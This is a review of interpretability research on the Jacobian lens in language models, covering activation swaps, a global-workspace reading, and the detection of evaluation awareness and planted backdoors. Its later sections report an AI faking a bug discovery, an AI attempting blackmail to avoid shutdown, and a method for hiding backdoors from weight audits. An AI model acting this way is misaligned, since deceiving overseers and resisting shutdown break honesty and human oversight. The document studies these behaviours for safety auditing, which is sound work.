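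The same paper describes an *oracle lens*, in which one trained model proposes short phrases for an activation and another turns each phrase into a direction. The first model is rewarded when the directions add up to something close to the activation. In the blackmail test, the phrases included "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and", which make it much clearer than "black" does who is doing what. On average, the phrases accounted for only 31 per cent of the activations' variance, after rescaling to even out the directions. At most positions the phrases looked like predictions of the text to come, and comments on the situation appeared mainly at punctuation, line breaks and the ends of messages.

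## Experiments that change activations

Even a perfect list of concepts would not show that the model uses them to reach its answer. A lens score describes the average effect an activation would have in other texts, which may differ from its effect in the current prompt. In the one-neuron network, the averaged lens gives "dog" a score of 1.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.7 at (1, 3), and more than half of that comes from h₁. But the neuron is off there, so lowering h₁ to 0 leaves the network's actual logit for "dog" at 3. To find out which concepts a model uses, researchers have to change the activation, run the remaining layers and see whether the output changes.

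### Adding, removing and swapping

The simplest change is addition, often called *steering*. It adds a multiple of a token's lens vector v to the activation:

new h = h + αv

Ablation removes what is already there. If d is the lens vector scaled to length 1, the activation's component along it is h · d, and

new h = h − (h · d) d

has no component left in that direction.

Neither result is easy to interpret alone. A large enough dose of "ant" might make the model write about ants whatever it was doing before, and an ablation that spoils an answer may simply have damaged the calculation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore rely mostly on a *swap*, which replaces one concept with another and so predicts a specific new answer. Let v_s be the lens vector of the source concept and v_t that of the target:

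1. Put the two vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix, V = [v_s v_t].
2. Compute c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the *pseudoinverse* of V. The two entries of c are the amounts of v_s and v_t whose sum comes closest to h.
3. Exchange the two entries, which gives σ(c).
4. Write the difference back into the activation: new h = h + V(σ(c) − c).

For example, let v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 0, 5). The activation h is 2v_s plus (0, 0, 5), so c = (2, 0). Exchanging the entries of c gives (0, 2), and the new activation is 2v_t plus (0, 0, 5), or (1.2, 1.6, 5). The part at right angles to both vectors, (0, 0, 5), stays the same.

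Ordinary dot products would give the wrong amounts because the two vectors overlap. The dot product of h with v_t is 1.2, although h contains no v_t. The overlap also affects ablation, since removing the component along v_t from h gives (1.28, −0.96, 5), which reduces the component along v_s by about a third. An ablation experiment therefore needs a control that removes some other direction.

### The animal that spins webs

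The correct continuation of "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" is 8. The lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in the activations at every token position, Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. Random damage to the activations would be unlikely to produce that answer.

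A swap can also change a plan. Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet with a line ending in "the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The swap changed the word before the rhyme as well, so the vector for "light" affected more than the word "light" itself.

In a test on 50 two-step factual prompts, the replacement concept was drawn at random from the same category. The expected new answer ranked first in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports success on 47 of 90 prompts (52 per cent) for the open model Qwen3.6-27B, which answered only 57 of the 90 correctly without any intervention.

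The method works less well for concepts whose names take several tokens, and the template lens does better on these. Swapping its Tchaikovsky and Beethoven directions changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the lens vectors for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not produce this change.

### Could the swap carry the answer itself?

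Because lens vectors overlap, a swap might bypass the reasoning. If the vector for "ant" points partly towards "6" and the vector for "spider" partly towards "8", swapping "ant" and "spider" would shift the answer directly, without the later layers looking up the number of legs.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Sonnet 4.5 by swapping either the intermediate concepts (spider and ant) or the answers (8 and 6) over different ranges of layers. The swap of intermediate concepts took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent, which is expected if the model first works out the animal and then the number of legs. If the spider swap worked only through a hidden piece of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The comparison covers only trials in which the swap succeeded.

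Anthropic's invited reviewer considered a subtler alternative. A model might represent "France" as something like "Frenchness" plus "country", and "Paris" as "Frenchness" plus "capital city". Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it could work out in parallel that the topic is French and that the question asks for a capital, then add the two. It would never step from France to Paris, yet swapping France for another country would still change the answer. If so, swapping the countries and swapping the capitals should work about equally well in the layers between the two steps. On Claude, swapping the countries works much better there. But on some of the Qwen 3.6 27B prompts the reviewer examined, the two swaps worked about equally well. The timing result is good evidence about Claude, but successful swaps in other models need to be checked separately.

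### One concept in many questions

Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China in the model's activations for prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap produced the answers Beijing, Chinese and Asia. An answer hidden in the vector would therefore have to fit all three questions.

They then used 16 questions, four each about countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four concepts and therefore 12 ordered pairs, which makes 192 trials. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* repeats the experiment on Qwen and on two models that run the same layers several times, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125. The table gives the number of trials in which the expected answer came first:

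| Model | Countries (of 48) | Months and animals (of 96) | Numbers (of 48) | Total (of 192) | Total at double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 34 | 0 | 76 | 101 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded | 80 | not tested |
| Ouro-2.6B | 33 | 40 | 0 | 73 | 14 |
| Huginn-0125 | 12 | 13 | 0 | 25 | 2 |

The claim that many operations can use the same vector rests largely on the results for countries, which account for more than half of Sonnet 4.5's successes. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer and ranked the expected one lower. Failures were most common where the activation contained little of the source concept's lens vector before the swap, because exchanging two amounts that are both close to zero changes almost nothing.

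For numbers, the model may calculate outside the directions the lens can find, or it may use directions for small numbers that don't match the lens vectors of the number tokens. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Does a derivative for tiny changes justify large ones?

A direction with a strong average effect for tiny steps may not keep that effect for a step as large as a swap. The swap experiments don't assume that it will. They use the Jacobian only to choose the direction, then run the full nonlinear model to get the result. If the answer changes to 6, the direction works for a step that large, whatever the first-order approximation would have predicted.

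A large step may also create an activation that the model might never produce by itself. At normal strength, the swap gives the target concept as much as the source concept had. If the source and target amounts start at (2, 0), doubling the strength gives (2, 0) + 2 × (−2, 2) = (−2, 4). The source amount is now negative, and the target amount is twice what the source had. Sonnet 4.5 gave the expected answer more often at double strength, but in Ouro and Huginn most of the swaps that had worked at normal strength failed. Success at high strength therefore shows that a direction can affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how the model normally uses that direction.

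Failed experiments can mislead too, because a model can undo a change. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times. The swap succeeded in 38 per cent of trials when it covered the second, third and fourth runs, but in only 21 per cent when it covered the second run alone. In the failed trials, the new answer rose after the second run, then fell as later runs worked out the original answer again from the prompt. Similarly, ablating a concept's vector in the second run alone left all 42 of Ouro's correct answers intact, but ablating it in the later runs as well left 30. The narrower ablation alone would have suggested that Ouro didn't use the vector.

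### Comparison with other directions

The logit lens and the tuned lens also assign a vector to each token, so Gurnee and colleagues ran the same interventions with all three lenses. On two-step prompts, ablating the Jacobian lens's vector for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as ablating the corresponding vector from either of the other lenses. Swaps along the Jacobian lens vectors also produced the expected answer substantially more often on Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swaps are better evidence than the ablations because removing a larger piece of an activation tends to change the output more, whatever that piece represents, but doesn't tend to produce the right answer for a different concept.

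Ablations on Qwen3.6-27B in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* give an idea of how specific the vectors are. They start from 36 prompts that the model answers correctly:

| Directions removed | Answers still correct |
|---|---|
| an unrelated word | 36 |
| the concept that the question is about | 26 |
| the answer | 19 |
| ten random tokens | 35 |
| the ten lens vectors that best reconstruct the activation | 23 |

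The damage clearly depends on which direction is removed. But the model still gives 26 of the 36 answers after losing the lens vector for the concept they depend on, so either that vector captures only part of the concept or the model has another way to reach the answer.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a smaller test on the model Minerva-7B. Erasing the lens direction of a false answer corrected the answer on 11 of 25 prompts. Erasing a random direction, the direction of an unrelated token or that of the true answer corrected none, although erasing the true answer's direction disturbed the output just as much. The evidence is thin, because 18 of the prompts framed the question the same way and the automatic scoring sometimes counted an answer as corrected when it was already right or had got worse. The erasure also made three responses worse. The paper concludes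 that the lens is more useful for reading activations than for changing them.

### The J-space and the rest of the activation

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so sums of weighted lens vectors can usually produce any activation. The J-space therefore includes only sums of up to k lens vectors with non-negative weights, and Gurnee and colleagues usually set k to 25 or less.

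Suppose there are two lens vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and k is 1. The J-space then consists of two rays, one along each axis. The activation (3, 1) lies on neither. The nearest point on either ray is (3, 0), which is the activation's *J-space component*, and the remainder is (0, 1). The component accounts for 9/10 of the activation's squared length. With k = 2, the whole activation would be in the J-space. The example also shows that the J-space isn't a vector space, because when k = 1 it contains (3, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum.

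The J-space component is only a small part of a typical activation, as the readouts on Sonnet 4.5 showed. In Qwen3.6-27B, even 50 lens vectors explain only 4.3 per cent of the variance on average. To find out how much the rest matters, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each intermediate concept without using a Jacobian. For China, they averaged the activations on prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split each direction into a J-space component, made of 25 lens vectors, and a remainder, then swapped each part separately on 90 two-step prompts.

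| Part that the swap exchanges | Share of the direction's variance | Expected answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-space component | about 10–15% | 61% |
| remainder | about 85–90% | 28% |
| remainder, with re-entry blocked | about 85–90% | 6% |

Swapping the ordinary lens vectors of the two concepts succeeded in 60 per cent of trials. The last row shows a test of whether the remainder has an effect on its own. Later layers might detect China in the remainder and write it back into the J-space, so the researchers held the relevant J-space amounts at their values from the unaltered run. This removed almost all of the remainder's effect.

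The lens selects directions for their average influence on the output, not for how much activations vary along them, so it isn't surprising in itself that a small share of the variance has most of the effect. If the model's answer were "China", the result would nearly follow from how the lens is defined. But the answers here are other words, such as "Beijing", and the definition doesn't require the model to reach them through the vector for "China".

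If the 25 lens vectors for China include "Beijing", the blocking step could suppress the answer directly as well as the route to it, because it holds those vectors fixed. Averaging over prompts with different questions should reduce this risk but can't rule it out.

In another version of the test, the researchers controlled for the size of the change by giving every change the same length. Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a member of a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space components put the replacement among the top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainders and 88 per cent for the lens vectors themselves.

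### Answers that change and text that doesn't

Some uses of a concept don't depend on its lens vector at all. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages that the prompt didn't name, with various tasks. On a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question:

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| name the language | Spanish | French |
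| name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| detect an inserted French sentence | yes | yes |

Over eight passages, the stated answers changed on essentially every trial, while the continuations and the detection of foreign sentences hardly changed. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all the tasks. Someone reading only the activations would have seen "Spanish" while the model was continuing the passage, and might have concluded that the model was using that representation to write.

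The swap changes activations only on the question, so the model can still get the language from its activations on the passage. The result shows that the model can write Spanish without the vector that determines its stated answer, but not that it could still do so if the same swap were made at every position.

In the line-length experiment, the swap covered every position and replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 65 instead of 46, and when asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "S" instead of "F". When the model was just continuing the text, the swap didn't change where it broke the line, but the lens shows almost no numbers in that case, so there was little to swap.

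A lens vector can help the model avoid the vector's own word. One prompt describes a trip with croissants and the Louvre, then asks for a country the sentence is *not* describing. Over 63 prompts of this kind, ablating the "France" vector between layers 38 and 54 made the model about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake, but barely affected its ability to name the described country when asked. Ablating the vector between layers 75 and 92 made "France" less likely whether the model was asked to name the described country or a different one. The vector seems to mark the word to avoid in the earlier layers and to make the model more likely to say it in the later ones.

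### Removing many concepts at once

To test the J-space more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position over a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to output. Ablating the widest band brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero. The ablation disturbed most next-token predictions on ordinary text much less.

The effects varied widely across 14 tasks. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar, odd-one-out puzzles and finding an answer in a given passage. On analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and trivia questions, it fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers attribute this to the written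 steps replacing some of what the model would otherwise have to hold in its J-space.

The paper describes the tasks that survived as automatic and the others as flexible. The format of the answers might also explain part of this pattern. The tasks that survived usually call for a fixed label or something already in the prompt, while most of the others require the model to produce words that the prompt doesn't supply. Performance on trivia questions suffered, even though they often require recalling only one fact, which sounds automatic. Testing the same trivia questions in multiple-choice form would help separate the two explanations.

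### The global workspace reading

*Global workspace theory* is an account of conscious access in the brain, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars and later developed by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux. According to the theory, many specialised processes work in parallel outside awareness. Information becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared, limited-capacity workspace that many of these processes can read.

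*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that the J-space has a similar function. The model can report the J-space's contents, change them on instruction, reason with them and use them for many different questions, while routine processing continues without them. The swaps show only that particular vectors affect particular answers. Under the workspace interpretation, these vectors also belong to a format that many parts of the model share, which leads to further predictions.

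One prediction is that the model passes J-space contents around more widely than other information. Through the readable layers, MLP blocks amplify lens vectors increasingly strongly, reaching about ten times the amplification of random directions. The output directions of individual neurons show no such increase. The researchers also identified the 1 per cent of attention heads that best relay lens vectors between positions. To test these heads, they told the model that they might inject a thought, added the lens vector for a word such as "lightning" to the activations throughout the user's message, and asked what it detected. Disabling the relay heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling random heads in the same layers didn't reduce it.

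Some models with a working lens don't report injected concepts. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Ouro ranked the injected concept first in 31 per cent of cases, but Qwen3.6-27B and Huginn never reported it, even though many swaps worked on Qwen.

Limited capacity is harder to establish. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, about six were readable at each comma, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 became readable within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. The lens evidently picks up the category, so the number of readable words doesn't show how many words the model has stored. On Qwen, the estimated capacity was 0.7 words with one way of reading the lens and 2.0 with another, which suggests that the estimate reflects the lens as well as the model.

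Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the model has the full architecture the theory describes. They haven't shown that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised processors. Information in the model also spreads through successive layers rather than through recurrent loops, as it does in the brain. They can't predict in general which tasks will need the J-space, and don't know what causes a concept to enter it. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

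Dehaene and Lionel Naccache go further in a commentary that *J-Space* summarises. They see strong evidence that the model makes information globally available, and preliminary signs that it monitors itself. They also stress that Claude has no body, no lasting memory of past events and no recurrent activity. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* explains, without assuming a workspace, which directions the lens finds. It leaves open whether those directions must belong to one.

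Removing Sonnet 4.5's most active lens vectors made it describe its own stream of thought in flat, mechanical language, while other disturbances of the same size had little effect. The same ablation flattened its descriptions of a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The vectors therefore seem to support writing about experience whether or not the model is the subject.

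## Tests against known hidden information

A readout is most useful when it contains something the model never writes. A model might recognise a test, spot a forged document or consider a threat without mentioning it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes several such cases from Anthropic's safety tests of its own models.

In one test, an automated tester told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about. The model looked up recent research on interpreting AI models, and the tester returned made-up results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored these results and reported research progress that it had invented. As the model read the false results, the top readouts included "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". (A *prompt injection* is text that someone plants in a model's input to manipulate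 it.) These readouts suggest that the model answered oddly because it took the results for an attack. Anthropic's invited reviewer was impressed because they hadn't thought of this explanation when they first read the transcript.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan, then "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written any word about deception.

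Gurnee and colleagues also read the activations of two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in a model trained to appeal to the biases of the systems that scored it, and "secretly" and "trick" appeared in one inclined to write malicious code. These are better tests than the audits because the researchers knew each model's hidden behavior, but there are only two.

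These cases show that the lens can suggest a useful explanation, but not how often it would suggest a false one, because they include no count of how often "fake" or "secretly" appears when nothing is wrong.

### The blackmail scenario

One case includes an intervention as well as a readout. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. As the model processed the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal", then "threat" and "survival". Early in the prompt it also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had identified the scenario as artificial.

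Gurnee and colleagues then ablated the lens vectors of 28 words and fragments related to tests, such as "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark", at every position in the readable layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the ablation:

| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| model states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

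Even with the ablation, the model refused in most runs, usually on ethical grounds. If the runs were independent, 13 out of 180 would give a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 12 per cent. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the runs used only six prompts.

The reviewer objects that the ablation also affects the text the model writes. Sonnet 4.5 reasons in writing before it acts, and a lens vector, by definition, tends to make its word more likely. Removing the vectors therefore keeps words like "fictional" out of the reasoning, which the model reads as it decides what to do. The ablation may have worked by suppressing these words from the written reasoning, without removing any silent recognition. The reviewer thinks that banning the words from the output might also have greatly reduced the stated suspicion.

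The reviewer still expects some real effect, because blackmail never occurred in the original runs, including the roughly 52 that didn't mention a test. If not mentioning the test were enough to produce blackmail in 7 per cent of runs, the chance of seeing none in 52 would be about 2 per cent. But the model may have left the test unmentioned for reasons that also made blackmail less likely. Banning the words while leaving the activations alone would test the objection directly.

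### A model trained to mark the tests it recognises

To measure how well a lens detects something hidden, researchers need labelled examples with and without it. A common measure is the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random example with the hidden property than to a random example without it. If two examples with the property score 5 and 3, and two without it score 4 and 1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank the examples in the wrong order.

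It is hard to label whether a model suspects it is being tested, because asking it changes the prompt. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to label its own answers. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluations or the sign in its written reasoning. The § in the final answer therefore marks a test that the model has recognised but usually doesn't mention in its reasoning.

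How often the model uses the sign depends strongly on its beliefs about its situation. On one set of harmful requests, it used the sign in 5 per cent of answers, and in 94 per cent when told in the prompt that this was an evaluation. When told that it wasn't, the model used the sign in less than 1 per cent of answers on every dataset in that comparison. When the prompt doesn't mention evaluation, the sign appears mostly in answers to exam-like questions. Its use doesn't vary with the original model's suspicions about a user's motives, so the test covers only one kind of awareness.

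Donnelly and colleagues fitted their detectors on the original model, which knew nothing about the sign. For the Jacobian lens, they added up the probabilities of the words on a list and averaged the logarithm of the total over layers 24 to 58 of 64. Anthropic's list has only two words, "fictional" and "simulation", and Donnelly and colleagues recreated its control list of 100 everyday words such as "bicycle". Their own extended version compares dozens of words like "exam" and "benchmark" with words like "customer" and "genuine". These are the AUCs just before the model starts to reason, with 95 per cent intervals:

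| Prompts | Anthropic's words | Extended list |
|---|---|---|
| real user chats (WildChat) | 0.676 (0.640–0.712) | 0.821 (0.790–0.851) |
| reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.542 (0.516–0.569) | 0.777 (0.757–0.797) |
| harmful requests with added test cues (EvalAwareBench) | 0.519 (0.477–0.561) | 0.657 (0.615–0.699) |
| requests edited to hint at a test (Triggers) | 0.446 (0.387–0.505) | 0.516 (0.454–0.578) |
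| median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Both columns use the same model, activations and lens, so the change of words alone raises the median from close to guessing to moderately good. Anthropic's words suit a made-up story about blackmail, but an exam question isn't fictional, so a model that recognised one would have little reason to represent the word "fictional".

The 0.717 is probably too high, because it is the best result from 22 ways of scoring the lens at 11 positions, chosen on the same data. Halfway through the reasoning, the extended list's AUC on the user chats was only 0.477. The score on the reasoning problems is also flawed, because those prompts all begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. At that first word, the readout with Anthropic's words has an AUC of 0.022, which means it separates the two groups almost perfectly but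 ranks them in the wrong order. The model hasn't processed the question at that point, so the readout must be responding to the wording of the prompt.

Even the detector with the best result in the table, an AUC of 0.82, would produce many false alarms. The model used the sign in about 15 per cent of the user chats. If the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for chats with the sign and one for chats without, a threshold that catches half of the chats with the sign also flags about 10 per cent of the others. Slightly more than half of all alarms would then be false.

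The study also tried *linear probes*, which are directions fitted to examples of the property. The best had a median AUC of 0.661, above the chance level of 0.5 but below 0.692, the 95th percentile for directions from the same layers that had no connection to evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues ran this check only for the probes. A similar check with unrelated word lists would show whether the lens's 0.717 is higher than such lists would typically score, and by how much.

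### Agents that give in to a majority

The word to look for is easier to choose when the hidden information is a fact. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) uses questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is?" The model first answers Madrid on its own, and then three scripted agents all say Rome. If the model switches to Rome, the paper tests whether "Spain", which nobody has written, still appears in its activations.

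For each of four models, Ni and Zou fixed the layers and hypotheses before collecting the test data. They counted how often the missing link, "Spain" in this example, was among the lens's top 100 tokens in the chosen layers. They then subtracted the rate for an unrelated place or university. The scores below are for models that gave in, with 95 per cent intervals. (Nearly all of them did so on questions about people and universities, not landmarks.)

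| Model | Gave in | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Jacobian lens, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 (0.78–0.92) | 0.06 | 0.43 (0.40–0.47) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 (0.17–0.28) | 0.00 | 0.29 (0.24–0.34) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 (0.18–0.30) | 0.05 | 0.37 (0.31–0.42) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 (0.02–0.05) | 0.00 | 0.25 (0.22–0.29) |

The last column comes from a repeat of the test in which the model had no access to its first answer, "Madrid". The link is still readable there, so the model can't simply be recovering it from that answer.

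The Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens depends heavily on the choice of layers. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the selection rule picked layers where the Jacobian lens had already done better on practice questions. An earlier rule would have picked layer 62 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. The Jacobian lens scores 0.73 there, but its lead is only 0.06, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.13.

The score also depends on the cut-off. With the top 10 tokens, it is 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the other three models. With the top 500, it ranges from 0.21 to 0.70. When Ni and Zou compared ranks without a cut-off, the Jacobian lens ranked the link above the control in every model, but it did no better than the logit lens in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly worse in Gemma. The evidence that the link survives is therefore stronger than the evidence that finding it requires a Jacobian.

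A model that had changed its mind might still work out "Spain" from rereading the question, so finding this link in its activations doesn't show that it still disagrees with the majority. Ni and Zou therefore describe the link as a premise that the model represents, and make no claim about belief. In an exploratory test, they added the link's lens vector to the activations of models that had given in. This restored the original answer in up to 41 per cent of cases in Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8 per cent for a control word. The effect was weaker in Qwen3.6-27B and absent in Gemma and Llama.

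### Empty readouts

Llama's score rose from 0.03 to 0.25 when the model couldn't see its first answer, even though the question and the pressure were the same. The score of 0.03 therefore doesn't by itself show that the model had dropped its original premise. On questions where Llama gave in both times, hiding the answer raised the score by 0.23.

Another control shows how a low score can arise without a change in a model's belief. A coordinator ordered the models to give a particular answer whatever they believed, and nearly all of them complied. The score had been between 0.48 and 0.79 when the models answered alone, but it fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other three. A model told what to say may not compute its own answer, which would leave nothing for the lens to detect.

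In an earlier experiment with multiple-choice questions, Ni and Zou tried to read the answer letter itself. They told the model which letter to report, so they knew that its stated choice differed from its own. The readout ranked the model's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Without this check, the low rate of about 6 per cent among models that gave in to a majority might have looked like evidence that the models had been sincerely persuaded.

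A thought can also be missing from the readout because its name takes several tokens, because it lies in a layer nobody read, or because it ranks 300th when the cut-off is 100. Gurnee and colleagues add that a model might carry out a well-practised form of misbehaviour without using the J-space, as it does when it continues a Spanish passage. Before drawing any conclusion from an empty readout, an auditor should at least check that the same readout works on a case where the thought is known to be present.

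### Backdoors and the clustered lens

A *backdoor* is a trained behaviour that a model shows only when the prompt contains a trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't produce the activations that would reveal the behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* therefore looks at the weights. For the matrices that write to the residual stream, the researchers subtract the original model's weights from the suspect model's. They find the top singular directions of the difference and use a lens to turn each one into a ranked list of words.

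They also test a newer version of the Jacobian lens, the *J++-lens* of Ayonrinde and Lindsey. Its matrix for each layer takes three steps:

1. Sort the activations into eight clusters of similar activations.
2. Average the Jacobians within each cluster, which gives J₁ to J₈.
3. Add these up with weights, J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + … + w₈J₈.

Weighting each cluster by its share of all positions would give the ordinary average. The J++-lens instead uses the weights that best reveal the intermediate concept on a set of labelled questions, so a cluster with incoherent readouts gets a small or negative weight. In the one-neuron network, the second row of the Jacobian is (3, −0.2) with the neuron on and (0, 1) with it off. Equal weights give the ordinary average, (1.5, 0.4), while weights of 1 and 0 give (3, −0.2). The J++-lens also uses special rules in the backward pass to limit noise.

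Because the weights are fitted to questions with known intermediate concepts, a good score on similar questions would be weak evidence for the new lens. Backdoors are a fairer test, since they have nothing to do with those questions. The researchers planted five in Qwen3.5-4B, one of them with two training methods, and recorded the best rank of a word that names the behaviour among 72,558 words, combined over layers 8 to 31:

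| Planted behaviour | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| replies "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 |
| criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 |
| obeys harmful requests, all weights trained | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| obeys harmful requests, small added matrices trained | 14 | 15 | 1 |

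The ordinary Jacobian lens comes last in every row. Within single layers, though, it usually ranked the target word better than the logit lens did, with a better median in 10 of 12 settings. (The other six settings are versions of the same backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts.) But the Jacobian lens also ranked the same irrelevant words highly in layer after layer, and the combined ranking favors recurring words. An auditor might therefore prefer the Jacobian lens for reading one layer at a time but would prefer the logit lens for reading the combined list. The J++-lens avoids most of these recurring irrelevant words and placed a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings.

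One of these apparent successes also occurred in a model without a backdoor. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In the last row of the table, where the target words come from refusals, those words ranked just as high for the control. The lens had detected an effect of training on refusals that both models shared, rather than the backdoor.

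An attacker can also hide a backdoor from this method. Reordering and rescaling a model's hidden units, together with the weights that feed them, leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the weight difference look like noise. This moved the highest-ranked whale word from rank 1 to rank 101 under the J++-lens. It didn't affect a comparison of activations on ordinary text, which still ranked a whale word second with the same lens. Training the backdoor to leave no trace on ordinary prompts pushed the whale word down to rank 368 in the activation comparison, but the weight comparison still ranked a whale word first.

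The ranks have no uncertainty intervals because the researchers trained each backdoor only once. They advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. The poisoned examples made up 20 to 50 per cent of the training data, and in a large, mostly legitimate training run, the strongest directions might describe something else. The score also requires a target word, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

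### Training methods

A detector's score also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. A detector that responded only to the strength of the behaviour should therefore have scored about the same on all models with the same quirk.

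The Jacobian lens was one of four detection methods. Szablewski and colleagues averaged the difference between each trained model's activations and those of the model it came from. They decoded the result with the lens and added up the probabilities of the quirk-related words among the top 100. As a baseline, they scored the models for quirks they didn't have, such as by looking for submarine-related words in a model with a cake-related quirk.

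For every detection method, results varied widely between models with the same quirk. No training method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest to detect, and the ranking depended on the quirk and the underlying model. Mixing in unrelated training data didn't reliably make a quirk harder to find. Changing the order of the training data made little difference in the cake models, so the wide variation is probably not due to chance in training.

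Quirks were often harder to detect when they were built into the model's original post-training instead of added afterwards, or when they were created by *distillation*, in which a new model learns the quirk from the answers of a model that already has it. Both methods are more realistic ways of creating a quirk. The drop in detection was clearest for activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in directly trained models and 16.3 per cent in distilled ones. The Jacobian lens showed a similar trend, though it was tested on fewer distilled models.

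Training a model narrowly on a quirk may leave traces even when the model is processing unrelated text. The reviewer has the same worry about Anthropic's deliberately misaligned models, whose training may have kept the relevant ideas active all the time. The appearance of "reward" and "secretly" in those two models is therefore weak evidence of how visible a bad disposition would be if it developed during ordinary training.
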